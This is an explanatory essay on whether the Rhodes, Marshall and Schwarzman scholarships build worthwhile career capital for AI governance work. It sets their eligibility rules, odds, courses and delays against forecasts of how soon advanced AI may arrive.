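# Rhodes, Marshall and Schwarzman scholarships as career capital for AI governance

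## The three scholarships and the idea of career capital

The Rhodes, Marshall and Schwarzman scholarships are awards for graduate study abroad. The Rhodes pays for two to three years at the University of Oxford, the Marshall for one to three years at any British university, and the Schwarzman for one year at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each goes to a few dozen Americans a year, nearly all in their twenties, and each has a reputation for having recipients who later hold public office. For that reason, the three often come up in career advice on AI governance, which is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Some advisers see them as a way into influential government posts. Critics argue that anyone who could win one would do more good by working on AI policy straight away. Many of these critics have short timelines, meaning they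 think AI that can do most human intellectual work, or automate AI research, will probably arrive within a few years.

### Career capital, direct work and opportunity cost

Career capital means the skills, connections, credentials and reputation that help a person have an impact later. Direct work is a job whose output addresses the problem, rather than study or training for a later job. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative use of the same time.

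Suppose a college senior wins a Rhodes Scholarship and also has an offer from a congressional committee that is drafting a bill on advanced AI. The committee job is direct work, since a good memo could change the text of the bill. Two years at Oxford might instead give the student career capital, in the form of a degree and friendships that lead to a more senior post. But the student would give up both the direct work and the career capital the job would have built, because committee staff learn how bills pass and get to know the people who pass them. The scholarship's advantage is therefore only the career capital it adds beyond what the job would have provided.

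### Who may apply and what each award pays

Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate and British imperialist, founded the oldest of the three scholarships through his will in 1902. In *Applications Open for 2027 Cohort* (2026), the Rhodes Trust describes it as an award for students who combine academic excellence with character, leadership and "a commitment to solving humanity's challenges", and says it has had more than 8,000 Scholars so far. Just over 100 people win one each year. Candidates apply through constituencies, which are countries or groups of countries with their own places and rules. The United States has 32 places, two for each of 16 districts.

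The age limit is the rule most likely to exclude American applicants. The Rhodes Trust, in *The Rhodes Scholarship for United States of America*, requires candidates for entry in 2027 to be between 18 and 23 on 1 October 2026. People who finished their first degree late can apply up to age 26, but only if they completed it on or after 1 October 2025. Applicants may be citizens, permanent residents or people with active DACA status, a federal protection for some who came to the country as children. The normal minimum grade point average is 3.70 out of 4. Unsuccessful candidates may apply once more, and winners cannot defer.

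The Rhodes Trust (2025) values an American award at about $75,000 a year, and up to $250,000 in total for the longest courses. The award includes Oxford's fees, a living stipend and travel. Loyola Marymount University (LMU) in California also lists a settling-in allowance and the surcharge that gives foreign students access to Britain's National Health Service.

The Rhodes is open to many nationalities, but fewer than a year ago. Until 2026, applicants from countries without a constituency could compete for a small number of Global Rhodes Scholarships, two of them in the class of 2026. The trustees have suspended these "with immediate effect", citing shifting strategic priorities (Rhodes Trust, *Global* page). According to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, the suspension covers the 2026–27 application cycle (*Rhodes Scholarship suspends Global Constituency applications*, 2026). The Canadian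 politician Chrystia Freeland became head of the Trust on 1 July 2026.

The British Parliament created the Marshall Scholarships in 1953 as thanks for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped Britain recover after the Second World War. The British foreign ministry provides most of the money. Marshall Scholarships' *2027 Rules for Marshall Scholarship Candidates* (2026) require applicants to be US citizens who graduated after April 2024 with a grade point average of at least 3.7 and have not already studied for a British degree. There is no age limit. Selectors look for academic merit, leadership potential and "ambassadorial potential", roughly a candidate's promise as a link between the two countries. Scholars receive tuition, flights, visa and health fees, and a monthly stipend, which was £1,452 in 2025–26, or £1,781 in London.

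The Marshall limits how much time a Scholar can spend in Washington. Scholars must spend most of their vacations in the United Kingdom, and they need permission for non-academic trips abroad, including to the United States. These trips should not exceed 30 days in an academic year, so a summer in a congressional office would be hard to fit in. Scholars can do part-time paid work in Britain, but their other awards and income together may not exceed £10,000.

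In May 2026 the British government announced that it would raise its grant to the Marshall Scholarship to £5 million a year and add ten places in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (*Marshall Scholarship gets £0.9m uplift to expand STEM awards*, 2026). It expects universities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to host five of the ten. For the 2027 competition the Marshall Commission, the government body that runs the scholarship, may also consider a candidate's choice of university in the final allocation, and it particularly welcomes plans to study outside Oxford, Cambridge and London. A proposal to study machine learning in Edinburgh fits those aims better than one to study politics at Oxford.

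The Schwarzman is the youngest of the three scholarships. Stephen Schwarzman, a co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, announced it in 2013 and modelled it on the Rhodes, and the first class arrived in 2016. Its premise is that future leaders in every country will have to deal with China and should know it first-hand. People of any nationality may apply if they hold an undergraduate degree, have good English and are between 18 and 28. The scholars all take the same one-year master's in global affairs, taught in English, and live in the same college on the Tsinghua campus. About two in five come from the United States and one in five from China. The scholarship pays for tuition, room and board, travel, health insurance and a modest stipend.

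None of the three scholarships requires winners to do public service afterwards. The Marshall Commission hopes that Scholars will act as lifelong ambassadors between Britain and the United States, and Rhodes selectors ask candidates how they will address "humanity's pressing challenges", but winners may go straight into banking. A scholarship's effect on AI governance therefore depends on what the winner chooses to do next.

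The eligibility rules also limit how long a person can work before applying. A Schwarzman applicant can spend five or six years in policy jobs first. Someone who graduated in May 2024 could have applied for the Marshall in September 2026, after more than two years of work. A Rhodes applicant who finished college at the usual age can work for a year or two at most.

### How many apply and how many win

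Nearly 2,800 Americans began a Rhodes application for the class entering Oxford in 2026. Their colleges endorsed 965 of them, 238 reached the final interview and 32 won, or 3.3% of those endorsed. For the next round, which ended on 14 November 2026, AP's *32 Americans named as Rhodes scholars have variety of interests* (2026) reported more than 1,000 endorsed candidates and again 238 finalists and 32 winners, so about 3% of endorsed candidates won. In both rounds, more than one in eight finalists won.

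Marshall odds are slightly better. Marshall Scholarships' *Application Demographics Report* (2026) lists 1,023 endorsed applicants, 156 shortlisted and 43 winners (4.2%) for the class of 2026. The British government's announcement, *Leading American students win 36 places on Britain’s prestigious Marshall Scholarship program*, reports 36 winners from 983 applications (3.7%) a year earlier. If the Commission fills all 50 places for 2027 and the number of applicants holds steady, the rate will rise to nearly 5%.

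On the record so far, an applicant should think of the Marshall as a two-year commitment, even though it has a one-year award that would suit someone in a hurry. In the round for 2026, 92 people applied for the one-year award, six were shortlisted and none won. Marshall Scholarships' *Marshall Competition Report 2025 2026* (2026) reports the same result for the previous round, in which four were shortlisted and all 36 awards went to two-year candidates. These are only two rounds, and the Commission now wants a broader spread between the one-year and two-year awards.

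The Schwarzman has admitted about 150 people a year in recent classes from several thousand applicants, so its acceptance rate is also around 3%. Its applicants come from around the world, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the American figures for the Rhodes and Marshall.

All these percentages are poor guides to one person's chances. The Rhodes and Marshall figures count only candidates whose colleges endorsed them, and no college may endorse more than 24 people for the Marshall, so the figures leave out much of the selection that happens on campus. Ivy League universities supplied 17% of endorsed Marshall applicants and 35% of the winners, so their candidates succeeded at about twice the average rate. That could reflect stronger candidates, better coaching or stricter screening before endorsement, and the totals alone cannot separate these. Applicants who put Oxford first did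 no worse than others in that round, with 13 of 267 winning (4.9%), against 4.0% of everyone else.

### From deadline to degree

Work on an application starts months before the official deadlines. LMU, for example, asks for Rhodes applications by 31 August so that it can decide whom to endorse. A Rhodes candidate also needs at least five references, four of them from academics.

For the current round, Rhodes applications opened on 1 July 2026 and closed on 7 October. Finalists attended in-person interviews on 13 and 14 November at their own expense, and the district committees announced the winners immediately afterwards. Winners must then apply to Oxford, which decides on admission separately. They arrive in October 2027, and those on a two-year plan finish in the summer of 2029.

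The Marshall follows almost the same calendar. Applications opened on 29 May 2026 and closed on 29 September, with interviews in November. A candidate has five days to accept an offer. Study begins in September or October 2027, and the two-year award lasts 22 months, so it too ends in the summer of 2029. The Schwarzman also closes in September for most nationalities, while Chinese applicants have an earlier round in the spring. The course begins the following August and lasts about eleven months.

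Someone who applied in autumn 2026 would therefore be free for full-time policy work in mid-2028 after a Schwarzman, or in mid-2029 after a Rhodes or Marshall. This delay matters a lot to people with short AI timelines. Winners who have already graduated can work during the ten months or so between selection and the start of term, though.

| | Rhodes (US applicants) | Marshall | Schwarzman |
|---|---|---|---|
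| Where | Oxford | Any British university | Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| Who may apply | US citizens, permanent residents, DACA holders; other countries have their own places | US citizens only | Any nationality |
| Age or recency | 18–23, in some cases up to 26 | Graduated after April 2024 | 18–28 |
| Length | 2–3 years, sometimes 4 | 1–2 years, 3 with a doctorate | 1 year |
| Latest class | 32 (just over 100 worldwide) | 43, rising to as many as 50 | About 150 |
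| Success rate | About 3% of endorsed candidates | 4.2% of endorsed candidates | About 3% |
| Deadline | 7 October 2026 | 29 September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Start and finish | October 2027 to summer 2029 | Autumn 2027 to summer 2029 | August 2027 to summer 2028 |
| Duty to serve afterwards | None | None | None |

### What a winner can study

Oxford has several degrees that bear on AI governance. The closest to government is the one-year Master of Public Policy at the Blavatnik School of Government. It is a policy master's, the professional degree in public policy, international affairs or security studies that many officials hold. The MSc in Global Governance and Diplomacy suits people interested in treaties and international bodies. The MSc in Social Science of the Internet covers how digital technology affects society, and a research degree in computer science offers technical depth.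 Because the Rhodes covers at least two years, a Scholar can take two one-year degrees, such as one technical and one in policy. Some of the new Scholars plan to combine fields in this way. AP reported that Evan Garrison, an aerospace engineer from Mississippi State University, intends to combine mathematical modelling and scientific computing with global governance and diplomacy. Asuka Koda of Yale, who has researched the adoption of AI in healthcare, has chosen the social science of the internet and international health.

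Rhodes winners have to apply to Oxford quickly. The deadlines for the public policy and global governance degrees, and for research degrees in computer science, now usually fall in the first few days of December, about three weeks after the Rhodes interviews. The Rhodes Trust asks every winner to apply for two courses in case Oxford turns them down for the first.

A Marshall Scholar can in principle take the same degrees, or go to Cambridge, Edinburgh or the London School of Economics instead. But the Commission pays for only one Scholar a year to take the Master of Public Policy, and the others who asked for it must go to their second choice even if Oxford has admitted them. That second choice cannot be at Cambridge or at any of the four large London institutions on the Commission's list, which include the London School of Economics. Scholars also cannot change their courses once they have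 an offer. The Rhodes is therefore a much more straightforward route for an American who specifically wants the Master of Public Policy.

Schwarzman Scholars all take the same master's in global affairs, with courses on leadership, China and world politics. Students who want to work on AI do so through electives and a final project. The degree offers less technical or legal depth than two years in Britain could. Unlike the British awards, the scholarship provides a year in China among Chinese classmates, which is most useful to someone who plans to work on AI relations between the United States and China.

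## The case that an elite scholarship opens doors in government

Supporters argue that a scholarship makes a person more likely to reach a senior government post, and to reach it sooner. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, has given most of the reasons for this view, though mainly in guides to graduate degrees in general. It has endorsed only one of the three scholarships by name, the Schwarzman, in a 2017 post.

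Its advice on policy careers contains no such endorsement of the Rhodes or the Marshall. A footnote to *US policy master's degrees*, its guide for people who want to work in the federal government, lists both as highly competitive funding for Americans studying in Britain. *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, updated in 2026, mentions the Rhodes only as an option for Chinese citizens. The case for these two scholarships is therefore an inference that if elite credentials help people in Washington, a Rhodes or a Marshall should too.

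### Why senior officials tend to have graduate degrees

80,000 Hours argues that people often need a graduate degree to advance in the executive branch and at think tanks, though less so in Congress. One reason is the General Schedule, the 15-grade scale that covers most federal jobs. Although relevant experience can often replace a degree, a bachelor's qualifies someone for GS-5, a master's or law degree for GS-9 and a doctorate for GS-11. For this reason, 80,000 Hours, in *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023), advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, which it thinks are very hard to rise from, and suggests getting a law degree or relevant master's first.

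Graduate degrees become more common at higher grades. In federal personnel data that 80,000 Hours analysed, 13% of GS-9 employees had a master's or equivalent and almost none had a doctorate. At GS-15, the top grade, the figures were 32% and 14%. But 42.5% of GS-15 employees had only an undergraduate degree. Some offices are much stricter in practice. At the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and regulations, almost 90% of staff have a graduate degree.

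Think tanks vary just as much in how much they value degrees. According to figures 80,000 Hours cites from Daniel Drezner's *The Ideas Industry* (2017), 53% of scholars at a group of think tanks founded before 1960 had doctorates, compared with 13% at those founded after 1980. For senior research jobs, a master's and several years in government often count as roughly equal to a doctorate. Most organisations that work only on AI policy are very young, so they may care less about degrees than older institutions.

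All this supports getting a graduate degree of some kind. 80,000 Hours thought urgency was rarely a decisive reason to skip a policy master's, even for people who worry that advanced AI will arrive soon. But people can get a degree without one of these scholarships, so the case for the scholarships depends on what else they provide.

### The famous name

A scholarship may add a stronger signal of ability. Policy master's degrees are not very hard to get into. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top schools admit between 15% and 50% of applicants, and heard that the rate was about 50% for Georgetown's security studies degree and the international relations degree at Johns Hopkins. The Rhodes and Marshall are far more selective. One reviewer of its guide said that employers treat university admissions "as a sort of scouting agency for top talent". If so, they should be more impressed by someone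 who has also won a Rhodes.

Washington may rely on such signals more than other places. 80,000 Hours argues that the policy world is so large that people constantly have to make snap judgments about strangers, and that they fall back on conventional credentials. It reports that graduates of Yale and Harvard Law have better chances of becoming political appointees or joining the Senior Executive Service, the layer of officials just below the appointees. One interviewee said that when officials learn a colleague went to Yale Law, they sometimes joke awkwardly that this person will probably be their boss one day.

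The example is weak evidence for the scholarships. 80,000 Hours calls the claim "perceived wisdom in DC" and says it collected no supporting data. It does estimate that Harvard and Yale law graduates who run for Congress have between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of winning a seat, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staffers. But law graduates spend three years learning a profession that government needs, while a scholarship winner may study something quite different. The estimates also don't separate the effect of law school from selection, since people who get into Yale Law might have done well anyway.

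A Rhodes Scholar also depends on employers recognising the scholarship, because an Oxford degree is less valued in American policy circles than one might expect. In a 2018 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, American professors of international relations each listed the five best master's programmes for a policy career. Georgetown appeared on 61% of the lists. Oxford was not in the top ten, and the only foreign school that was, the London School of Economics, appeared on 18%.

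Prestige probably matters most at the start of a career. Chris Blattman, a University of Chicago professor quoted in the guide, thinks an elite school is most valuable to ambitious people with little experience, because a better first job can help them advance faster. Most Rhodes and Marshall winners fit that description. Blattman also suspects that the school's name matters little after a few years. If the scholarship works the same way, its main benefit is a better first or second job.

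### Friends and contacts

Employers fill many policy jobs without advertising them. According to 80,000 Hours, they often hire people whom they or their colleagues already trust, so connections with professors, classmates and alumni are among the most valuable things a student gets from a master's degree. A contact can mention an opening, recommend a candidate or explain which office is writing a rule. 80,000 Hours also regularly heard people with government experience recommend finding someone who is rising quickly and may one day run your field, and becoming indispensable to them.

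A scholarship could help with this through both classmates and older alumni. Selectors choose people partly for leadership, so a winner spends a year or more among classmates who have a better than usual chance of becoming senior. These friendships may not help for a long time, because most of the classmates will be junior for years. Older alumni can help sooner, which favours the Rhodes and Marshall over the much younger Schwarzman.

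But many of the people a scholar meets may not go into government. A Rhodes class includes future doctors, novelists and physicists from dozens of countries. Georgetown's security studies degree takes 200 to 300 students a year, all of whom have chosen security policy, and most work or intern while they study. Contacts made through the scholarship are likely to be more varied and perhaps eventually more eminent, but fewer of them will know when a Senate committee has a job opening.

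### No tuition and no debt

A scholarship also spares its winner the debt of a master's degree. 80,000 Hours put tuition for the top American policy master's degrees at about $31,000 to $66,000 a year, using figures mostly for 2023–24. Over two years, Georgetown's security studies degree cost about $88,300 and Harvard's Master in Public Policy $115,320, before rent and food. Across all subjects, people finishing a master's owed $64,800 on average. Government jobs pay much less than corporate ones, so someone with loans of that size may feel unable to take a junior post in Congress that a scholarship winner could accept.

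Winners are also free to choose their employer, whereas many government scholarships require service in return. The State Department's Rangel and Pickering fellowships, for example, commit students to five years as Foreign Service Officers, which would be a long time for someone who wanted to move to wherever the important decisions on AI were being made.

The scholarship's funding is less of an advantage for the strongest candidates. Princeton and Yale charge no tuition for their main policy master's degrees, and someone who could win a Rhodes would have a good chance of getting into one of them. The money matters most to people whose realistic alternative is an expensive degree with little financial aid.

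### Scarce knowledge of China

In *The Schwarzman Scholarship* (2017), 80,000 Hours and Helen Toner, who later became director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended the Schwarzman as a way to learn about China. They expected China to become more important in AI research and other fields, and said few Westerners had even a passing familiarity with the country. They also liked that the program mixed Chinese and foreign students, which would make it easier to find local friends than on an ordinary exchange, and that it was open to graduates in any subject.

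Toner and 80,000 Hours endorsed the Schwarzman programme mainly as a bet on the value of knowledge of China, and hoped that prestige would follow. They had little other evidence, because the first class was only just graduating. They conceded that the programme did not yet seem particularly well known or prestigious, but took some encouragement from its advisory board, which included Tony Blair, Condoleezza Rice and Colin Powell.

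A year later 80,000 Hours added "China specialist" to its priority career paths and published a guide to the path. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* lists two scholarships as worth considering for their influential networks, first the Schwarzman and then the Yenching Academy at Peking University.

The shortage of such people seems real, though nobody has measured it well. In *China-related AI safety and governance*, 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than a tenth of them, or under 100 people, try to improve coordination between China and the West. The field has grown since that 2021 estimate, but even if the true number is now several times higher, a few more capable people could make a difference.

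### What the Schwarzman year provides

How much a year at Tsinghua helps fill this gap depends on what students do there. Saad Siddiqui and Kevin Wei (2022) described the programme in detail on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Siddiqui had just graduated and Wei was about to start, so neither was impartial, and neither could yet say how the scholarship had affected their careers. They also drew on comments from other alumni.

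The contacts they describe are unusually relevant to AI governance. Xue Lan, the dean of Schwarzman College, also headed Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and chaired an expert committee on the subject under China's science ministry. Students could shadow party officials on field trips and talk to Tsinghua professors. Jason Zhou, an American in the class of 2021–22, told Siddiqui and Wei that the year had greatly improved his network in Chinese policy circles. But Zhou already spoke mostly fluent Mandarin when he arrived, and he still barely got to know any Tsinghua students outside the programme.

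The Chinese classmates are easier to meet, but many of them already know the West well. Jordan Schneider, a Yenching graduate who commented on the review, wrote that only five of the 24 Chinese nationals in Schwarzman's class of 2021 had gone to university in mainland China. Most of the others had studied in the United States or Britain. These classmates may still become influential, but an American could have met some of them without going to Beijing.

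The most direct route from the Schwarzman programme into policy was a set of year-long fellowships, which it funded at the Wilson Center in Washington, Chatham House in London, and the Asia Society Policy Institute and the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Only current students could apply. Fellows had a lot of freedom over what to research, and some worked on technical standards for AI. Schwarzman Scholars' *ten year anniversary* feature gives a similar example from climate policy. Taylah Bland, class of 2022, took Mandarin throughout the year and then joined the Asia Society Policy Institute, where she is now a senior program officer. However, Bland had already studied at New York University's Shanghai campus, and programmes tend to publicise their most successful graduates.

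The teaching is a weaker attraction. Classes are usually introductory because the students come from so many different fields, and the programme limits how much reading professors can set. Students have only two one-hour Mandarin classes a week, or less than 100 hours over the year, whereas 80,000 Hours thinks conversational fluency takes 6 to 18 months of full-time study. But Siddiqui mentioned a friend who started with no Chinese and reached roughly an upper-intermediate level by the end, with the help of extra classes outside the programme.

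Siddiqui and Wei estimated that under 5% of each class, or about seven people in a class of 150, seriously worked on China-focused research skills. More students gained useful knowledge of a particular subject. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, most graduates leave with some familiarity with China rather than scarce expertise.

Light coursework leaves time for other things. The authors thought students could fairly easily keep up a 10-hour side project for most of the year, and some did internships three days a week. Students also typically spend May and June on internships. Someone who used all this time for research on Chinese AI policy would give up much less direct work than the length of the course suggests. This takes some discipline, however, and Zhou was surprised by how much time the classes took.

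Siddiqui and Wei also compared what graduates did next, using the programme's internal data and public figures from several universities, but they did not publish the numbers. Schwarzman graduates went into consulting, finance and technology at rates comparable to those of MBA graduates from Harvard, Stanford and Chicago. They were more likely than the MBA graduates to join governments or nonprofits, but less likely than people with policy degrees from Harvard and Georgetown. They were also more likely than either group to go on to further study.

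This comparison is only weak evidence against the Schwarzman as a way into government. People choose a policy degree when they already want a policy job, while many Schwarzman Scholars always meant to go into business, so it is a poor guide to how a student set on AI governance would do. The authors advised people not to apply if they had no plans for a China-focused career, had little interest in Mandarin or wanted deep skills that another programme could teach better. One commenter was more enthusiastic, arguing that if employers care mainly about the credential, a prestigious degree that takes only one year is a good use of time.

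### How the advice stands in 2026

80,000 Hours recommends the Schwarzman less warmly than it did in 2017. In its guide to policy master's degrees, it advises most people against both the Schwarzman and Yenching. It says neither is a good place to learn how American policy works or to meet the people who make it, and that time in China can complicate a security clearance. It makes an exception for people who are very interested in China and do not want jobs that need a clearance.

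80,000 Hours' guides for people who want to specialise in China are more favourable. It still suggests applying to Schwarzman or Yenching to build expertise and connections. It says readers "might also consider" the Schwarzman, but thinks an impressive credential is probably more useful than living in China, and generally advises going to the highest-ranked university possible. For someone who could win any of the three scholarships, that reasoning seems to favour a Rhodes or Marshall, although 80,000 Hours does not draw this conclusion.

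80,000 Hours has also become less enthusiastic about credentials in general. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, part of its rewritten career guide, argues that the best career capital comes from doing impressive work, not from well-known employers or formal credentials. It describes continuing into graduate school as one of several common defaults that "can be OK". The author, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, believes that starting the organisation provided better career capital than a job in investing would have. However, the guide still presents graduate school as the most common way to prepare for a policy job for people who cannot yet get one.

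In its current review, *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours calls policy master's degrees "particularly useful in DC" and says senior roles often require or strongly prefer a graduate degree. But it also says a job that demonstrates real knowledge of AI is often worth more than a generic policy background. A Rhodes Scholar who spends two years at Oxford studying machine learning and publishing work on how to regulate it would have both the degree and the expertise, and would rely much less on the scholarship's prestige than one who takes a general politics course.

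## The case for starting AI policy work now

Even a well-used scholarship takes a year or more, and critics think the next few years will be unusually important for AI governance. Lawmakers are writing the first rules for advanced AI in 2026 and 2027, and early rules often shape later ones. Few people work on these rules, so one more capable person can make a difference. If AI that can do most intellectual work arrives before 2030, the most important choices may be made before a scholar has a job from which to influence them. Someone able to win a Rhodes could probably also build a lot of career capital by working instead.

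Most people who make this argument are discussing graduate study in general. The closest thing to a debate about one of the three scholarships is in the comments on Siddiqui and Wei's review of the Schwarzman. The commenter who had praised the programme's short length was surprised that Wei might do another degree afterwards. The commenter wrote that it would be a major downside if employers didn't treat the Schwarzman as a final degree, because a year of full-time work is a lot to give up. Wei replied that employers do treat it as one, and that the vast majority of Scholars take no further degree, according to the programme's internal data.

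Someone who takes the Schwarzman and then finds they need a two-year policy master's will have spent three years studying, a year more than most Rhodes Scholars.

In a talk at Stanford in June 2026, Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that a PhD followed by a postdoc and tenure is no longer a safe plan if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, arrives within three years (Huxiu, *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构*, 2026). A researcher might spend two years on a result that a new model can soon beat with a single prompt. The advice was for young scientists, but Sohl-Dickstein listed AI policy among the fields worth entering, so a student who spent two years at Oxford researching AI policy would be following part of it.

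### Which years a scholar would miss

For most applicants, the next chance to apply is in autumn 2027. A student who wins a Schwarzman then will start in August 2028 and finish in mid-2029. A two-year Rhodes or Marshall will run from autumn 2028 to summer 2030.

These dates weaken the critics' argument as it applies to someone still in college. A student who graduates in spring 2028 can't take a full-time job working on the rules of 2026 and 2027, with or without a scholarship. The scholarship would make them miss work between mid-2028 and 2029 or 2030, when officials will be enforcing the first laws and deciding what to add. Someone who has already graduated would miss the same period but give up more, because by then they could have a year or two of policy experience.

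Applying will take time in 2027, and most candidates won't win. Even the Schwarzman application, which is less work than the Rhodes, requires essays of 750 and 500 words, two 100-word answers and three references. A student could instead spend some of that time on an internship or on writing about a bill.

Waiting might also make a first job harder to find. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, recently wrote that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff who have doctorates or are working towards them (Furman (2026), *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*). Many friends and former colleagues reacted badly, but if he is even partly right, there could be fewer junior policy jobs by 2029 or 2030. On the other hand, if AI can do most junior work, a new graduate who goes abroad gives up little direct work.

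### How soon advanced AI could arrive

The downside of waiting depends heavily on AI timelines, and forecasters disagree by decades. Some of the shortest timelines come from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If so, that AI could arrive within weeks of the 2027 scholarship interviews.

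Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

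The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, having decided that the model's figures were too confident (AI Futures Project). By November, the whole team expected the more advanced milestone in 2027. A student who applies in autumn 2027 will probably see different forecasts.

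Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, also expects AI to advance quickly but is less sure. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, July 2026), he called fully automated AI research "imaginable" in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, and some of them, such as original insight, may be hard to train with current methods. Getting better at coding, where a computer can check the answer, may not help much with messier work. A company that automated all its research could still lack enough computing power to run experiments.

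Other experts think AGI is much further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected AGI in 2047. On this view, someone who leaves Oxford in 2030 will probably have many years before AGI to use what they gained there.

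Recent experience is a reason to be wary of the longer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters were among the furthest off, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The groups in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, for example, predicted that AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but one model passed three hours before the survey closed.

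Still, 18 months is a short test, and people can underestimate AI progress over the next year without being wrong about 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews several kinds of expert forecast and concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That would give scholars more time to use their career capital, and governments would need people to run the agreement. But someone has to help bring about the pause first, which is a strong reason to work on it now.

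### How much a scholarship has to add

A simple calculation shows how timelines and career capital combine. A college freshman devised it for a choice between two routes into technical AI safety research. One is to sprint, by learning machine learning full-time and contributing as soon as possible. The other is to invest, by staying in school and building stronger foundations. The freshman supposed that short and medium timelines were equally likely. Sprinting would produce 5 units of impact under short timelines and 2 under medium ones, while investing would produce 0 and 50. The expected values are then:

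Sprinting: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

Investing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

Investing is better by a wide margin. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, sprinting is better only when 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 50(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be more than about 91%.

The freshman made up these numbers and told readers to try their own. The result depends almost entirely on the 50, which makes investing 25 times as valuable as sprinting under medium timelines. That ratio might be reasonable for a beginner choosing between solid training and none, but it is much too high for a scholarship whose winner could otherwise build career capital in a policy job.

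If the scholarship instead makes someone 20% more effective under medium timelines, investing is worth 2.4 rather than 50. Sprinting now is then the better choice whenever short timelines are more than about 7% likely. The table shows the threshold for other values, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Value of investing under medium timelines | Compared with sprinting | Sprinting wins if the chance of short timelines is above |
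|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 times | 91% |
| 7 | 3.5 times | 50% |
| 4 | 2 times | 29% |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 17% |
| 2.4 | 1.2 times | 7% |

The answer therefore depends on how much the scholarship adds. Someone who thinks short and medium timelines are equally likely should take it only if it would make them at least 250% more effective later. Someone who puts the chance of short timelines at 10% needs a gain of a little under 30%. Nobody has measured the gain from any of the three scholarships, but 30% is much more plausible than 250%.

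The example understates the case for scholarships in one way, because it gives them no value under short timelines. A scholar can do some useful work during the course, such as a side project in Beijing. Governments will also still need to enforce laws and negotiate agreements after AI can automate research. If the scholar achieved 2 units under short timelines instead of 0, the 7% threshold would rise to 12%, and the 29% threshold to 40%.

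Short timelines count against a scholarship mainly if the most important decisions come while the scholar is abroad. If the decisive period is over by the end of 2027, a student who graduates in 2028 will start either a job or a scholarship too late to affect it. That possibility is a reason to start working on AI policy before graduating.

### Does urgency rule out a degree?

80,000 Hours accepts that urgency is a reason to avoid graduate school, especially a US PhD that takes about six years and has little to do with the urgent problem. But it rarely considers urgency a decisive reason against a policy master's. It notes that some of these degrees are much shorter than others, students may be able to research relevant topics, and some courses let them work part-time or even full-time.

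This reply works better for a degree in Washington, where evening classes often leave the day free for policy work, than for the scholarships. A student in Oxford or Beijing can't combine study and work in that way, and the Marshall's limits on travel make even a summer in Washington difficult. 80,000 Hours also advises most undergraduates to work for one to three years before a policy master's, partly to find out whether they want a policy career, but many Rhodes applicants would be too old for the scholarship by then.

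A similar debate about PhDs began in early 2023, when an adviser at 80,000 Hours argued in a personal post that AGI timelines should make little difference to whether someone does one, and that how well the person suits the particular PhD matters much more. People also tend to treat a median forecast as a deadline. At the time, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was July 2027, but forecasters also gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it already had. Even if all work after AGI were worthless, a six-year delay would leave someone with 41/91, or 45%, of their expected impact, so a PhD that made them a bit more than twice as effective would be worth it. The adviser didn't trust the Metaculus numbers, but thought that more uncertainty made it even less sensible to plan around one date.

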